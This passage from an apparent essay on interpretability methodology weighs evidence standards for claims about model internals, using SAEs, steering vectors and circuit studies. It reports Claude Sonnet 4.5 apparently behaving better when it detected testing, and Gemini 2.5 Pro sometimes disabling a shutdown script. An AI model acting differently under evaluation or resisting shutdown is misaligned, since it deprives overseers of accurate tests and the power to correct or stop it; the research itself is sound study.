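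They think the strongest argument for this approach is that it seems impactful, but they also draw on their own experience with SAEs. They spent much of 2024 trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active latents, and found it hard to say what the improvements meant. They learned more from testing a concrete prediction, that classifiers built on SAE latents would perform better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was largely wrong, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

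Their leading example of success comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model could detect when it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. To show that it does, the evidence has to rule out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail later. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a "refusal" feature that was found on chat data but failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

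Nanda and colleagues anticipate part of this, so the disagreement is partly about where to start. They warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", yet miss real deception. They also accept predictions derived from a hypothesis about a model's internals as proxy tasks, so a test of a head's role could qualify.

A method's success has to generalise, but a correct account of the parts isn't the only way to show that it will. Researchers can test the method again on a new kind of text. The argument for needing a correct account is stronger when no such test is possible, for instance because the concern is a future model or a situation that nobody can safely create.

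In the Sonnet example, the steering effect was enough to show that the 0% couldn't be taken at face value. Reading the 8% as an estimate of how the model behaves when it isn't being tested also requires assuming that the vector removes awareness of the test and little else. If it also disrupted the model's judgement, some of the 8% would be a product of the steering.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao defends the older goal of full understanding. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that researchers who know why a method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

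He also points to progress. The IOI circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each, 1,664 in total, and leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. Gao and his collaborators trained models in which most weights are zero, and found circuits with about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. These circuits also passed a somewhat harder test, which replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over all the training text instead of over the task's sentences.

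Like the IOI circuit's scores, that test applies to the whole set of parts, so it can't confirm what each part does. Role claims probably benefit most from the circuit's small size. It has only six parts and few connections, so someone can check what each part reads and writes, and Gao says a day is often enough to understand such a circuit.

The drawback is that this method requires training new models instead of explaining existing ones. *Weight Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* acknowledges that these models are extremely expensive to train and that the method will probably never produce frontier models directly. One commenter on Gao's post adds that self-repair and attention heads that suppress the answer make even approximate explanations of existing models difficult in practice.

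### When an effect is enough

An effect claim is enough when someone wants only the effect, on inputs like those they have tested. For example, a developer who wants a model to refuse fewer harmless requests needs to know how well a steering vector works, what it damages and whether a better prompt would do the same. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies, that a feature can remain useful for control even when its mechanistic interpretation fails. Effects are also enough for choosing which components to study further.

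Diagnosing the cause of a behaviour usually takes more evidence than fixing it. Nanda and colleagues describe tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and it always complied once the prompt said that shutdown took absolute precedence. That result is enough for fixing the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because a model that preferred to keep running but obeyed sufficiently firm orders would have done the same. The support for confusion over this alternative comes from the written reasoning.

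Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form, and a neuron that controls that choice. In the training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is inferring gender from a profession, which may be an unwanted bias, or it might detect men, in which case the model is doing what a translator should. Ablating the neuron has the same effect in both cases, so one would have to test the model on sentences about female doctors and male nurses to tell which it detects.

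### One sentence at three strengths

Nanda and colleagues list, among the things SAEs have revealed about language models, "that they have representations of entities they do and do not know facts about". Joshi and colleagues' guide would put "representations" at level 3, though a reader could also take the sentence to mean only that some latents respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar names. For the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B, one could write any of these instead:

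| Strength | Sentence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | This latent tends to be more active on names about which Gemma gets every tested fact wrong. | Activations on names that played no part in choosing the latent |
| Effect | Adding this latent's direction, at the published strength, makes Gemma decline more questions about unknown entities. | Steered and unsteered answers, random vectors of the same size, and a check for damage to other abilities |
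| Role | This latent registers that a name is unfamiliar, and later components use it to decide whether to answer. | Names that vary spelling, rarity and familiarity separately; removal and rescue within the natural range; the later components that read the latent; tests of rival roles |

Che and Li's results support the first two sentences, because the latent separated unknown from known entities on new names and steering made Gemma decline much more often.

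They don't support the third, because removing the latent's natural difference had no clear effect on how often Gemma declined. A larger steering effect would not have supported it either, because steering set the latent to values it never normally takes.

The first sentence is enough for Nanda and colleagues' purposes. They cite the finding as evidence that SAEs can reveal things nobody was looking for, and say this mattered more than what it showed about why models make things up.
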